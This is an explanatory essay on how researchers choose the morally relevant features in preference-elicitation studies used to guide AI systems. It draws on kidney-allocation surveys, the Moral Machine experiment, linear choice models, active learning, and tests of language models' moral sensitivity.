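# Who chooses the morally relevant features: top-down and bottom-up selection in moral elicitation studies for AI systems

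## What a moral elicitation study is and where its features come from

A moral elicitation study collects people's moral judgments on cases in order to guide or train an AI system. Researchers have asked, for example, who should receive a scarce kidney and whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. They usually run these studies because there are no agreed principles to program. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that ethicists have argued over the right principles for centuries, and they propose aggregating people's opinions on concrete dilemmas instead.

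Someone has to describe a case before anyone can judge it, and every description leaves most things out. A patient has an age, a job, a family, perhaps a criminal record, and a favourite football team. Whoever writes the cases decides which of these the participants see. In some studies the developers decide alone, and in others they leave part of the decision to the people whose judgments they collect.

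### The parts of a question

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical question from the kidney study *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024). Both patients would gain 25 years of life from the transplant. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. The participant chooses which of the two should get the kidney.

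A feature is a property of a case that the study describes and may vary, such as weekly work hours in this example. The possible values of a feature, such as 10 and 30 hours, are its levels. A pairwise comparison is a question that shows two cases and asks which should be preferred. This example is also a forced choice, because the participant must pick one of the two patients and cannot abstain, call them equal or propose something else.

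A forced choice can have more than two options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), one experiment offered participants the two original responses to a dilemma, and another added a compromise and a reframed alternative. Participants given the longer list still had to select a single option.

A vignette study is a survey that randomly varies the features of short case descriptions to measure how each feature affects people's judgments. Random variation separates each feature from the rest of the description, so if people favour young patients over old ones, researchers can attribute the difference to age. Conjoint experiments apply the same method to choices between profiles. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), each participant completed 13 choice tasks, and the researchers drew new levels of seven features for each task.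 Participants were about 24 percentage points more likely to choose an AI with a great capacity for moral judgment than an AI with none. The experiment measured moral concern for AIs and was not meant to train one, but many moral elicitation studies use the same design.

### Two patients and one kidney, from start to finish

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) carried out every step from choosing features to running an algorithm, on a scale small enough to follow by hand. They studied kidney exchanges, in which patients who have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with one another. An algorithm searches for the set of trades that yields the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the choice among them determines which patients go without a transplant.

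The researchers began by choosing the features. They asked 100 workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The team discarded attributes that the existing US allocation algorithm already covers, such as medical compatibility, and kept only the categories that more people wanted to include than exclude. Age led with 80 mentions for inclusion and 10 against. Behavioural health (diet, drug use and other things that people supposedly control) had 53 and 5, general health 44 and 9, and dependents 18 and 5. The researchers kept the top three categories, after which support fell sharply. They acknowledge that their instructions gave age as an example, which probably inflated its count.

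Freedman and colleagues then wrote the cases, giving each feature two levels: 30 or 70 years old; one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis; no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. In this step, the researchers made many choices that no participant asked for, such as turning a broad concern about lifestyle into a number of drinks. They warn that a result for alcohol and skin cancer may not carry over to other examples of the same categories.

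A new group of 289 people then each judged all 28 pairs, which produced 8,092 comparisons. The researchers shuffled the order of the questions and swapped the positions of the two patients for half the participants. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94.0% of the comparisons that included that profile, while the old patient with cancer who drank heavily won 6.4%.

The researchers converted these choices into scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient a positive score p and sets the chance that A is chosen over B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). With the top patient's score fixed at 1, the second-ranked patient scored 0.236 and the last scored 0.003.

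The researchers in this study fitted one model to everyone's answers, so they didn't need a separate step to combine people's views. Noothigattu and colleagues instead fitted a model to each voter and averaged the weights across voters. Their system then chose the option with the highest value under the average weights. They also proved that, under their statistical assumptions, this option would win or tie for first under a wide family of voting rules. Both methods lose information about how people differ. An average weight near zero can mean that nobody cared about a feature, or that half the voters cared a lot in one direction and half in the other.

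The last step is to apply the scores. Freedman and colleagues' algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, treating all patients alike, and then uses the scores only to choose among solutions that reach that number. They limited the scores to this role because the survey never asked anyone to weigh one favoured patient against two others. In simulations of five years of matching, the old and new algorithms both matched about 61.7% of pairs overall, but the new one matched the top-scoring kind of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-scoring kind.

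Noothigattu and colleagues object to using such scores as weights at all. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. This seems right, but it matters little here. When Freedman and colleagues replaced their scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the matches barely changed, so the results depended almost entirely on the order. The objection would matter if someone used the scores to trade one patient against several. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend their weights for real exchanges. They would want doctors, patients and policy-makers involved, and more than two ages considered.

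### The linear choice model

Most of these studies rely on some version of the same mathematics. Write a case as a vector x = (x₁, …, x_d), a list with one number for each of its d features. The model gives the case a value, or utility:

u(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Each w is a feature weight, the number that expresses how strongly a feature moves the choice. The chance that a person chooses A over B then rises with the difference in value, in what statisticians call the logistic form:

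P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

When the two values are equal, the chance of choosing A is one half. As A's value rises above B's, the chance approaches 1 but never reaches it, which allows for wavering and error. Only differences count, so a feature at the same level in both patients cancels out, as the 25 years of life do in the question about patients A and B. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent, since substituting p = e^u turns its formula into this one. Noothigattu and colleagues use the normal curve instead of the logistic one and get a similar S-shape.

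Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which only the three features determine a patient's score. The logarithms of their published scores give weights of roughly −2.4 for being 70 instead of 30, −2.0 for heavy drinking and −1.2 for cancer. (Their table seems to print some of these scores beside the wrong patients; if the scores are matched to patients in numerical order, the effects multiply as the model requires.) An otherwise healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily has a value of −2.0, and an otherwise healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank has a value of −2.4. With this difference of 0.4, the formula gives the younger patient about a 60% chance of the kidney.

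Despite the word "utility", the model does not presuppose utilitarianism, as Keswani and colleagues note in their 2024 paper, because a weight can be placed on a patient's past misbehaviour as well as on the good the transplant would do. Its assumptions include additive independence, which means that each feature contributes its own amount whatever the others are. A plain weighted sum cannot represent the view of someone who cares about a patient's dependents mainly when the patient is young, unless the researchers add a term for the combination. The assumptions also include complete information, which means that the researchers have access to everything the person explicitly uses to decide. Whether that holds depends on who drew up the list of features and how.

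### Who proposes, who removes, who weighs

In top-down feature selection, developers or researchers fix the features in advance, based on literature, law, guidelines or their own judgment. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) chose eight features of kidney patients this way for *Moral Change or Noise?*, after reviewing transplant practice and earlier studies. The features include years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. The researchers say the list includes attributes that people consider morally relevant, so lay opinion had some indirect influence on it. However, the 404 participants whose answers they analysed could not change the list.

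In bottom-up feature selection, participants name the considerations they find relevant and researchers build the features from their answers. Researchers can gather these answers through interviews, as in the kidney study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which analysed the reasoning that participants reported. In a mixed design, developers and participants both shape the list of features, at different steps. In Freedman and colleagues' study, for example, participants supplied the candidate features and researchers cut them to three.

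Different people can propose a study's features, remove some of them, and set the weights of those that remain, so a single label for the whole study does not distinguish these three decisions. In the vehicle system of Noothigattu and colleagues, the votes came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors crash dilemmas. Researchers had already chosen the 22 features, which cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 character types. Then 1.3 million visitors supplied the judgments that set the weights. The process can fairly be called participatory if one adds that the public took part only in the weighting. Visitors could not remove gender from the list of features, though they could answer as if it did not matter and hope that others did the same. Noothigattu and colleagues call the choice of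 features potentially contentious and ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives.

Removing a feature is easy to overlook because it leaves little trace in the final model. Participants in the kidney study had some say in removals, since enough "ought not" answers would have eliminated a category. They favored counting dependents by 18 to 5, but the researchers dropped the category anyway. After that, the 289 judges had no way to give a patient's children any weight. The researchers also dropped criminal record, which had only nine supporters, though Freedman and colleagues think it possible that 30 of the 100 would have said yes if asked directly. People do not always think to propose features they would readily approve, so a short list of volunteered features is weak evidence that the missing ones do not matter to anyone.

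Researchers can also have good reason to remove features. Most participants in the kidney study did not find race an acceptable basis for priority, and the researchers left it out of the patient descriptions so that the algorithm could not learn to use it. They acknowledge that the remaining features can still introduce subtler bias.

### Another meaning of the same words

Machine ethics, the field concerned with building moral considerations into machines, was already using "top-down" and "bottom-up" in a different sense, which goes back to *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005). In a top-down approach, programmers give the machine an ethical theory or a set of rules, which it applies to the facts. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns its behaviour from examples or experience; Wallach (2007) traces the inspiration to evolution, developmental psychology and theories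 of learning. These terms describe how a machine acquires its moral behaviour, but not who decided what it would take into account.

In *Contextualizing Artificially Intelligent Morality*, a summary of work with Laura Montoya, Roberts (2023) distinguishes technical, theoretical and political senses of "top-down" and "bottom-up". In the political sense, ethics is top-down when companies or governments set it and bottom-up when it comes from the people. Feature selection is closest to this sense because it also concerns who has the power to decide.

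Freedman and colleagues call their kidney system a "hybrid" in the machine-ethics sense, meaning that the list of features serves as a minimal piece of theory and the system learns the rest from judgments. Their study is also a mixed design in how its features were selected, but the two need not go together. The vehicle system of Noothigattu and colleagues is bottom-up in the machine-ethics sense because it learned its weights from millions of votes, but its features were chosen top-down. The reverse would occur if a hospital asked patients which considerations should count and then had an engineer program their answers as fixed rules.

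## How the feature list limits what a model can learn

When researchers leave a feature out of a moral elicitation study, they cannot learn how much people care about it. They may also get the wrong weights for the features they kept. Both problems follow from the linear choice model.

### Features that never differ

A feature cancels out when it is at the same level in both patients. If a feature never differs between the patients in any question, its weight has no effect on the model's predictions for those questions. A weight of 5 then fits the answers as well as a weight of −5, and collecting more answers to such questions doesn't help determine which is right.

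Software still returns a number for a weight that the answers do not depend on. Keswani and colleagues, for example, fit their models with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The penalty is smallest at zero, so such a weight is set to zero. Anyone who later reads the weights could easily mistake this zero for a finding that people don't care about the feature. A feature missing from the list also has no effect on the finished system, because there is nowhere to enter it.

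A model cannot learn the effect of a feature that never varies, even if the feature appears in every question. Suppose a kidney study always showed two patients who would both gain 25 years of life. That number might change how participants weigh the other features. Waiting time, for example, could matter less to them than it would if both patients stood to gain only two years. The fitted weights would then hold for patients who gain 25 years, and the study would not show how the weights change for anyone else.

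### What participants assume about what they cannot see

If participants judged only what was on the screen, a missing feature would at least leave the other weights alone. But people may fill in the gaps. Here is an invented example. Suppose people really value a 30-year age gap at 0.3 in favour of the younger patient, and each dependent at 0.5. The study shows only age. Participants assume that the younger patient probably has small children at home, and so has one more dependent than the older one. Their choices then reflect both considerations, and the model credits all of it to age:

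fitted age effect = 0.3 + (0.5 × 1) = 0.8

Now the system meets real patients, whose dependents are on record. The model still adds 0.8 for the younger patient every time.

| Real case | True difference in value | True chance of choosing the younger | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient has one more dependent | 0.8 | 69% | 69% |
| Same number of dependents | 0.3 | 57% | 69% |
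| Older patient has one more dependent | −0.2 | 45% | 69% |

In the last row, people who knew the facts would lean slightly towards the older patient, but the model leans clearly towards the younger one. This error affects the patients who don't fit the stereotype, such as a 70-year-old who looks after a disabled spouse.

Researchers often test a model on survey answers that they held back from fitting, but this check would not catch the problem, because the participants made the same assumption in those answers. The model would predict that 69% of participants choose the younger patient, and 69% would do so. The problem can also arise when only some participants make the assumption. If half assumed an extra dependent and half assumed no difference, the fitted effect would be about 0.54, roughly halfway between 0.3 and 0.8.

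Researchers can tell participants to treat the patients as alike in every respect not shown. If participants comply, the age effect is no longer distorted and returns to 0.3. But the model still gives dependents no weight, so in the last row it would predict 57% when the true figure is 45%.

Health economists worry about the same thing in discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between options described by a few varying attributes. *Do patients' preferences prevail in hospital selection?* compared such a survey with the hospitals the same people had used. Insurance claims did not record who had recommended a hospital. Based on their model, the researchers expected this omission to change the estimated weights of the other attributes, but they did not measure the effect.

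It is harder to establish how often participants in moral studies fill gaps this way, because they may never mention the guess. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* recorded the reasons people stated in its kidney interviews, and acknowledges that it could not detect considerations people used without voicing them. The size of the effect in any given study is therefore an open question, but the direction of the error is predictable if we know what people assumed.

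### The price of a long list

A study can't remove this limit by listing every feature that might matter, because nobody could compare two patients on all of them. A literature search for *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, a choice experiment on life-saving health programmes, found more than fifty potentially relevant characteristics, including age, fault, marital status, wealth, race, responsibility for others and criminal record.

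The number of possible questions grows very fast as features are added. With three two-level features, Freedman and colleagues had 28 possible pairs of patients and could ask every participant about all of them. Eight two-level features make 256 possible patients and 32,640 pairs. Researchers can fit a plain weighted sum without an answer for every pair, since it has only one weight per feature. To learn whether features interact, they also have to estimate a weight for each pair of features: 3 for three features, 28 for eight and 1,225 for fifty. Many leave interactions out for this reason. *Eliciting preferences for outpatient care experiences in Hungary* estimated only the separate effect of each attribute, to keep the number of questions down in an already long survey.

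Participants' patience also limits how many features a study can include. According to *Developing attributes for discrete choice experiments in health*, leaving out an important attribute can bias the results or make them useless, while including too many can make the task too complex to elicit preferences. A tired participant may look at two rows and skip the rest. The skipped features then get weights near zero, and researchers can't tell from the answers alone whether the participant thought them morally irrelevant or had stopped reading.

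Overlapping features cause a different problem. Suppose someone favours young patients only because they have more years left to gain. Age gets all the weight if the study shows age alone, but none if it also shows years of life gained. The person's views are the same in both studies, so a weight measures how much a feature counts on one particular list and can't simply be carried over to another.

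When two features always rise and fall together, as they nearly do in some real records, the answers determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 0.8, weights of 0.8 and 0 fit as well as 0.4 and 0.4. The kind of penalty that Keswani and colleagues use produces the even split, so a participant who cares strongly about one feature appears to care moderately about both. Researchers can prevent this by varying the two features independently, but then they have to show participants some odd patients, such as a 75-year-old who would gain 40 years.

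### The right features, wrongly combined

Even a complete list of features doesn't guarantee a good model, because people may not add the features up. Some use thresholds, as participants in the kidney interviews did. For example, a person might care whether a patient has any dependents, giving that a weight of 0.9, but not care how many. If researchers asked this person many times about every pairing of patients with 0, 1, 2 and 3 dependents, and fitted a single weight per dependent, the best fit would be about 0.26.

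The model describes this person poorly. It understates the one distinction that matters to them, which is whether a patient has any dependents. The person chooses a patient with one dependent over a patient with none 71% of the time, but the model predicts 56%. The model also predicts that the person will choose a patient with three dependents over a patient with one 63% of the time, when the person is indifferent between the two.

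Researchers can let a model learn a threshold by giving each level of a feature its own weight, though this requires more questions. But they have to suspect a threshold first, and a feature with only two levels can't show one. Freedman and colleagues' patients were either 30 or 70, so we can't tell from the data whether respondents had a steady preference for younger patients or applied a cut-off at 65.

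Additive independence can also fail. Keswani and colleagues cite Shelly Kagan's essay *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), which argues from contrasting cases that the moral status of an act is not always the sum of separately weighted factors. If Kagan is right, a plain weighted sum can misrepresent people's moral judgments even when their reasoning is sound.

### Better questions do not fix a bad list

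When participants can answer only a few dozen questions, researchers can choose those questions by active learning. A program uses the answers so far to pick the next pair likely to be most informative. Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether this still helps when the model's assumptions fail. They used simulated agents, so they knew each agent's true preferences.

In the basic setup, each agent had a random weight between −1 and 1 for every feature, and each feature took values from 1 to 10. The researchers varied the number of features from 3 to 15 and the number of comparisons from 5 to 50. They fitted a linear model to the answers, checked its predictions on 1,000 new comparisons, and averaged the results over 50 agents.

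The study compared random questions with two active methods. One picks the pair that the current model scores as closest to a tie. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks the uncertainty about the agent's preferences and picks the pair whose answer should reduce it most. Both methods beat random questions when the agents were consistent and used a weighted sum of the listed features.

Keswani and colleagues then gave the agents preferences that the linear model could not represent:

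- Some agents used if-then rules, such as favouring patients over 50 and ignoring the exact age. With few features, the active methods did about as well as random questions or worse. With many, the Bayesian method had a marginal lead after 30 comparisons.
- Some agents let features interact. Accuracy fell as the number of interactions rose, and the active methods kept their lead only while interactions were few compared with features.
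- Some agents used features that the model did not include. The more features were missing, the lower the accuracy and the smaller the benefit of active learning.

Active learning searches only among the models the researchers allowed. It can do no better than the best weighted sum of the listed features, though it may find that sum sooner.

In the simulation of missing features, the agents knew the hidden values, much as a doctor knows things about a patient that are not in the record, but survey participants in the invented example about age have to guess them. A hidden feature that varies at random acts like noise and makes predictions less accurate. Guesses that correlate with age bias the weight on age, and asking more questions would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

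The effect of noisy answers depended on where the noise came from. In one version, the agent valued both patients correctly but wavered when choosing between them, which matters most when their values are close. The Bayesian method outperformed random questions even when this noise was high. In the other version, the weights varied from question to question, and active learning helped only when the variation was small.

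People's answers are noisy. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* repeated six comparisons in each of ten sessions, and in some of these, participants went against their own majority choice 10 to 18% of the time. Many participants' fitted weights also shifted between sessions, which looks more like the harmful kind of noise.

The researchers also simulated agents who changed their minds partway through, including some who saved effort by dropping every feature except the one they cared about most. With five features and a change after ten comparisons, the Bayesian method was outperforming random questions again within about ten more comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active methods did no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because they had chosen later questions using answers that no longer applied.

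These results show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. The agents' weights were random, so a missing feature mattered on average as much as a listed one, whereas a careful team would probably omit minor features first. Keswani and colleagues suggest allowing interactions by default and letting regularisation remove the ones that aren't needed. That could help with features that people combine in unexpected ways, but it can't recover a feature that nobody listed.

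### Finding the features in the first place

With a ready-made table, the judge also doesn't have to notice what matters. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in the short cases used to test language models. Writers keep the details with obvious moral import and leave out incidental ones such as the weather and the furniture. They use loaded verbs such as "steal" and end on an explicit dilemma. Readers also expect a text to be relevant, so they assume that whatever it mentions must matter. This assumption also applies to people in moral elicitation studies. Someone who has never thought about a patient's weekly work hours may start to treat them as relevant because the table has a row for them.

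To see how much this help matters, the researchers ran two experiments with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and a group of ordinary people read 12 cases. For each case, they named up to five morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 raters in each experiment then compared pairs of answers.

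The first experiment used published cases in which the relevant features were obvious. The second used new cases that hid them among other details. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is fit for a cat. The text mentions the warm day, a passing train and his height. It also describes three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him, but never uses the word "neglect". Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and the question is what else he should do.

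On the published cases, raters thought that four of the six models identified the relevant features better than the human answers did, and none did worse. On the new cases, no model did better and three did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 above the human answers on the published cases and 0.35 below them on the new ones. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would prefer its list of features to the human one about 53% of the time on the published cases and 41% on the new ones. Two models also weighted the features worse than people did, but none was significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions. The models seem to struggle mostly with the early steps, which a feature table does in advance.

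However, the two experiments used different cases, so the irrelevant details may not explain the whole reversal. The scores are also relative to human answers, which the researchers had picked as the best of several for each case, so stronger human answers in the second experiment would make the models look worse. In the published version, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) add that they used GPT-4o, one of the models they were testing, to edit the new cases.

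Irrelevant text can change verdicts as well. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short unrelated stories, some pleasant and some unpleasant, before moral questions. After unpleasant stories, the small model Llama-3.2-3B became over 30% less likely on average to choose the rule-following action, even in cases with a clear answer. That is the paper's most dramatic result. For GPT-4.1, most of the effects were not statistically significant.

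Newer models seem steadier. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the relevant features of 1,000 cases with and without added noise. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but it changed their content less. On a measure of similarity in meaning, lists for the clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

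This weakens the 2025 result as a guide to current models, but a stable list can still miss morally relevant features. As the researchers point out, a model that gave the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable. An average can also hide a lost feature. If four out of five features match at 0.87 and the fifth at only 0.60, the list still scores about 0.82.

None of these experiments tested a choice model fitted to a feature table, so they bear on such systems only indirectly. They suggest that a good score on questions in table form measures only how well a model weighs the features it is given. For a kidney exchange that works from structured records, this may be all the system has to do, and the main danger is a missing row. But if a hospital had a language model fill in the table from doctors' notes, the language model might overlook a line about the brother a patient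 cares for. The table would then show no dependents, and the choice model would rank the patient accordingly, however well its weights matched people's views.

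## Autonomous vehicle experiments with features fixed by researchers

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions about self-driving car crashes from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The researchers fixed the features themselves. Others have used the answers, or only the list of features, to build a voting system, to test driving software and language models, and to compare rules for collective decisions.

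### What visitors saw

Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and which could stay on course or swerve. In one example, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. After 13 accidents, the site compared their choices with those of other users and offered an optional survey.

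The researchers varied nine factors. Six describe the potential victims: their species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness, and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

Awad and colleagues explain that earlier surveys had typically tested a single preference, such as saving many lives over few or young people over old, or a simple combination of two or three. A dozen preferences together produce millions of possible scenarios, too many for a conventional survey, but a popular website could collect enough answers. This explains why their list of factors is long and connects some of them to earlier research, but it doesn't explain why the list includes fitness or social status. The article introduces the nine factors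 only as those that the site's "exploration strategy" focuses on.

### How the site built its scenarios

According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, each full session contained two scenarios for each of the six victim factors and one with randomly drawn characters. In the gender scenarios, the program drew one to five female characters and put their male counterparts on the other side, so a female doctor might face a male doctor. In the age scenarios, it could pair a boy with a man or an elderly man. In the number scenarios, it put the same group on both sides and added extra characters to one side.

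The program then combined each of these scenarios with the three situational factors. It could assign the groups to staying and swerving in two ways, arrange passengers and pedestrians in three ways, and set the crossing signals in three ways, which makes 18 versions of every scenario. The site could generate about 25.6 million distinct scenarios, not counting the random ones.

This design determines which combinations of features researchers can study. Signals vary within the age scenarios, so researchers can test whether people judge a child as harshly as an adult for crossing on a red light. But none of the site's 20 character types is an unfit child or an elderly athlete, so they can't test whether fitness matters more at one age than another.

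The researchers also had to turn abstract factors into pictures. To vary "social value", the program used homeless people and criminals as low-value characters, and pregnant women, doctors and executives as high-value ones. For the main analysis, Awad and colleagues compared only homeless people with executives, to focus more cleanly on social status. They say in a footnote that the term refers to how society perceives these characters, and that they do not endorse valuing any humans above others.

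### What visitors preferred

For each factor, Awad and colleagues estimated an average marginal component effect, which is the chance that visitors spare characters with one level of the factor minus the chance that they spare characters with the other level, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For age, the effect is 0.49 in favour of the young. When one side is younger and visitors must spare one side, the two chances add up to 1, so visitors spare the younger side roughly 75% of the time and the older side roughly 25%.

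The rounded effects below come from *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), which used the human results as a benchmark. A range means the figure is rounded differently in different parts of the paper.

| Visitors preferred to spare | Effect |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| The young over the old | 0.5 |
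| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| People of higher over lower status | 0.3 |
| The fit over the unfit | 0.2 |
| Women over men | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 |

An effect of 0.1 is small. It means that visitors spared the women about 55% of the time.

Because the program varied the features at random, this method doesn't need the linear choice model's assumption that people add up weighted features. The result still depends on the mix of scenarios. If visitors are less protective of children who cross on red, for example, showing more red lights would reduce the measured effect of age.

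Awad and colleagues also compared the preferences of the 492,921 visitors who completed an optional survey on age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Men and women both favoured sparing women, though women more strongly. The researchers also compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters that differed in the strength of their preferences. The visitors had chosen to play an online game, so the sample wasn't representative, despite its size.

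### What the screens left out

Every outcome in these scenarios was certain death. The site also had symbols for injury and for an unknown outcome, but visitors could use them only in a separate mode for designing their own scenarios. Awad and colleagues say they left these outcomes out of the main task for simplicity, and they don't analyse visitors' scenarios in their article.

A real car would have to act on estimates. Suppose swerving has a 30% chance of killing one person, while staying on course has a 10% chance of killing three. The expected number of deaths is 0.3 either way. We can't infer from the Moral Machine data which option people would prefer, since no visitor compared two risks. A designer could multiply each weight by the probability of death, but that would rest on the designer's own assumption about how people think about risk.

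Inside Science reported the team's view that the dilemmas still matter when risks are small. A car's position on the road might shift only a little danger from its passengers to a cyclist, but over millions of such situations, more cyclists or more passengers will die, depending on the position chosen. The team calls this the statistical trolley problem. This is a good reason to think the trade-offs are real, but people might not make them the same way they do in the dilemmas, because someone who would sacrifice one identifiable person to save two might still object to a policy that shifts small risks onto cyclists.

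The screens also showed little about who had created the danger. The brakes failed suddenly, and visitors could not tell whether the owner had skipped a service or the manufacturer had ignored a defect. The crossing signal was the main clue to anyone's fault. A visitor who favoured pedestrians because the passengers had chosen to ride in the car could not express this reason separately from a general concern for pedestrians.

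### A rule against using some of the features

In 2017, the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published its own rules on which features should count morally. Awad and colleagues describe them as the only official guidance at the time on the moral choices of autonomous vehicles, and compare them with their results.

Rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life, which agrees with the strongest preference in the data. Rule 9 does not settle whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, which the public strongly favoured. It also prohibits any distinction based on personal features. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, give age, gender, and physical or mental condition as the rule's examples. The visitors' strong preference for saving the young conflicts with this prohibition.

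The commission and the Moral Machine team both selected their features top-down, but they disagree about whether a feature such as age may be used at all. More answers from visitors can't settle this, because someone who thinks that a car must never consider age wants the feature excluded, not given a low weight, and thinks that even a large public preference is the wrong kind of reason to include it.

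Rule 9 also forbids people involved in creating traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. The website barely represented this consideration. Its contrast between passengers and pedestrians is at best a rough substitute, since a pedestrian who runs into the road has also created a risk.

### What the researchers wanted the data for

Awad and colleagues argue that engineers and ethicists can't settle the ethics of self-driving cars alone, because people who reject the principles built into the cars may refuse to buy them or accept them on the road. They conclude that anyone designing ethics for AI should at least be aware of public morality, but they do not say that cars should do whatever the majority prefers. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page on the Moral Machine gives a similar aim, to help manufacturers and regulators understand what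 may undermine trust in driverless cars.

In the German case, Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers may decide not to give children special status. They say that policymakers who make this choice should be ready to explain it and to face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

For this purpose, it makes sense to vary features that the law may forbid. If the researchers had left age out, a government that wanted to ban its use would not know how unpopular the ban might be. The forecast depends on accurate measurement, however, and Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the study's format created the apparent preference for unequal treatment. The study's researchers published a reply to this criticism.

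The argument for including age is weaker if someone plans to train a system on the answers, because the system will learn to act on age.

### Turning the answers into votes

Noothigattu and colleagues trained a system, and three of them had also worked on the Moral Machine experiment. They write that its website was originally meant to help researchers understand how people make such decisions, and that they realised the same data could also be used to automate those decisions.

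The researchers had about 18.3 million comparisons, but the average visitor had answered only about 14 questions. They added the total number of characters to the 22 features shown on the screen, so each visitor's model had 23 weights. They fitted a model for each visitor and then averaged the weights across visitors. With fewer answers than weights, very different sets of weights can fit the same visitor's answers equally well.

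In their simulations with 20 voters, 10 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models gave the same winner from five options as the true preferences 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, this fell to 74.6%. The real visitors had answered about half as many questions, with slightly more than 20 features. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate individual models, though they expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average. They also cite later work by Kim and colleagues that improved predictions by assuming that individual weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's model also uses other people's answers.

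On the real data, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of choices between two options and 95.1% of choices among ten. Averaging therefore loses little of what the individual models contain, but these figures don't measure how well those models match the visitors' choices.

Adding the total number of characters as a feature also makes the weights harder to interpret. The total is the sum of the 20 character counts, so raising its weight by any amount and lowering all 20 character weights by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. The system can still make decisions, but the weight on the total alone doesn't show how much visitors cared about saving more lives.

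Averaging can also leave people who reject a feature unable to stop the system from using it. Suppose that 60% of voters give being a woman a weight of 1, and the other 40% give it 0 because they think gender should make no difference. The average weight is 0.6. When a man and a woman are alike in every other respect, the system spares the woman every time, just as it would if all voters had given a weight of 1. The objectors' votes can change the outcome only when gender competes with another feature.

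Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show more generally that averaging can disadvantage a minority. They represent each group's weights as a vector and assume that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. The share of cases on which two groups disagree is then proportional to the angle between their vectors. The averaged vector lies between the two, and the closer it is to a group's vector, the more of the disputed cases that group wins.

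Suppose a minority makes up 30% of the population and its arrow is at right angles to the majority's. The weighted average of the two arrows is about 23 degrees from the majority's. The minority then wins 23/90 of the disputed cases, or about 26%, slightly less than its share of the population. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, it wins only about 13%. The minority therefore loses the most influence when the groups disagree most.

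This assumes that everyone reports their preferences honestly. If the groups can exaggerate, the majority can always report weights that make the average match its own true preferences. Feffer and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone within a group agrees, so the percentages are not estimates for real populations. They argue that the basic problem remains when people within a group differ.

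A developer who wanted to follow the German rule could remove features from the finished system. If "personal features" covers everything that distinguishes one human character from another, the 18 human types would have to be merged into one count of people. This would reduce the original 22 features to five: the number of people, the number of dogs, the number of cats, whether the victims are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally.

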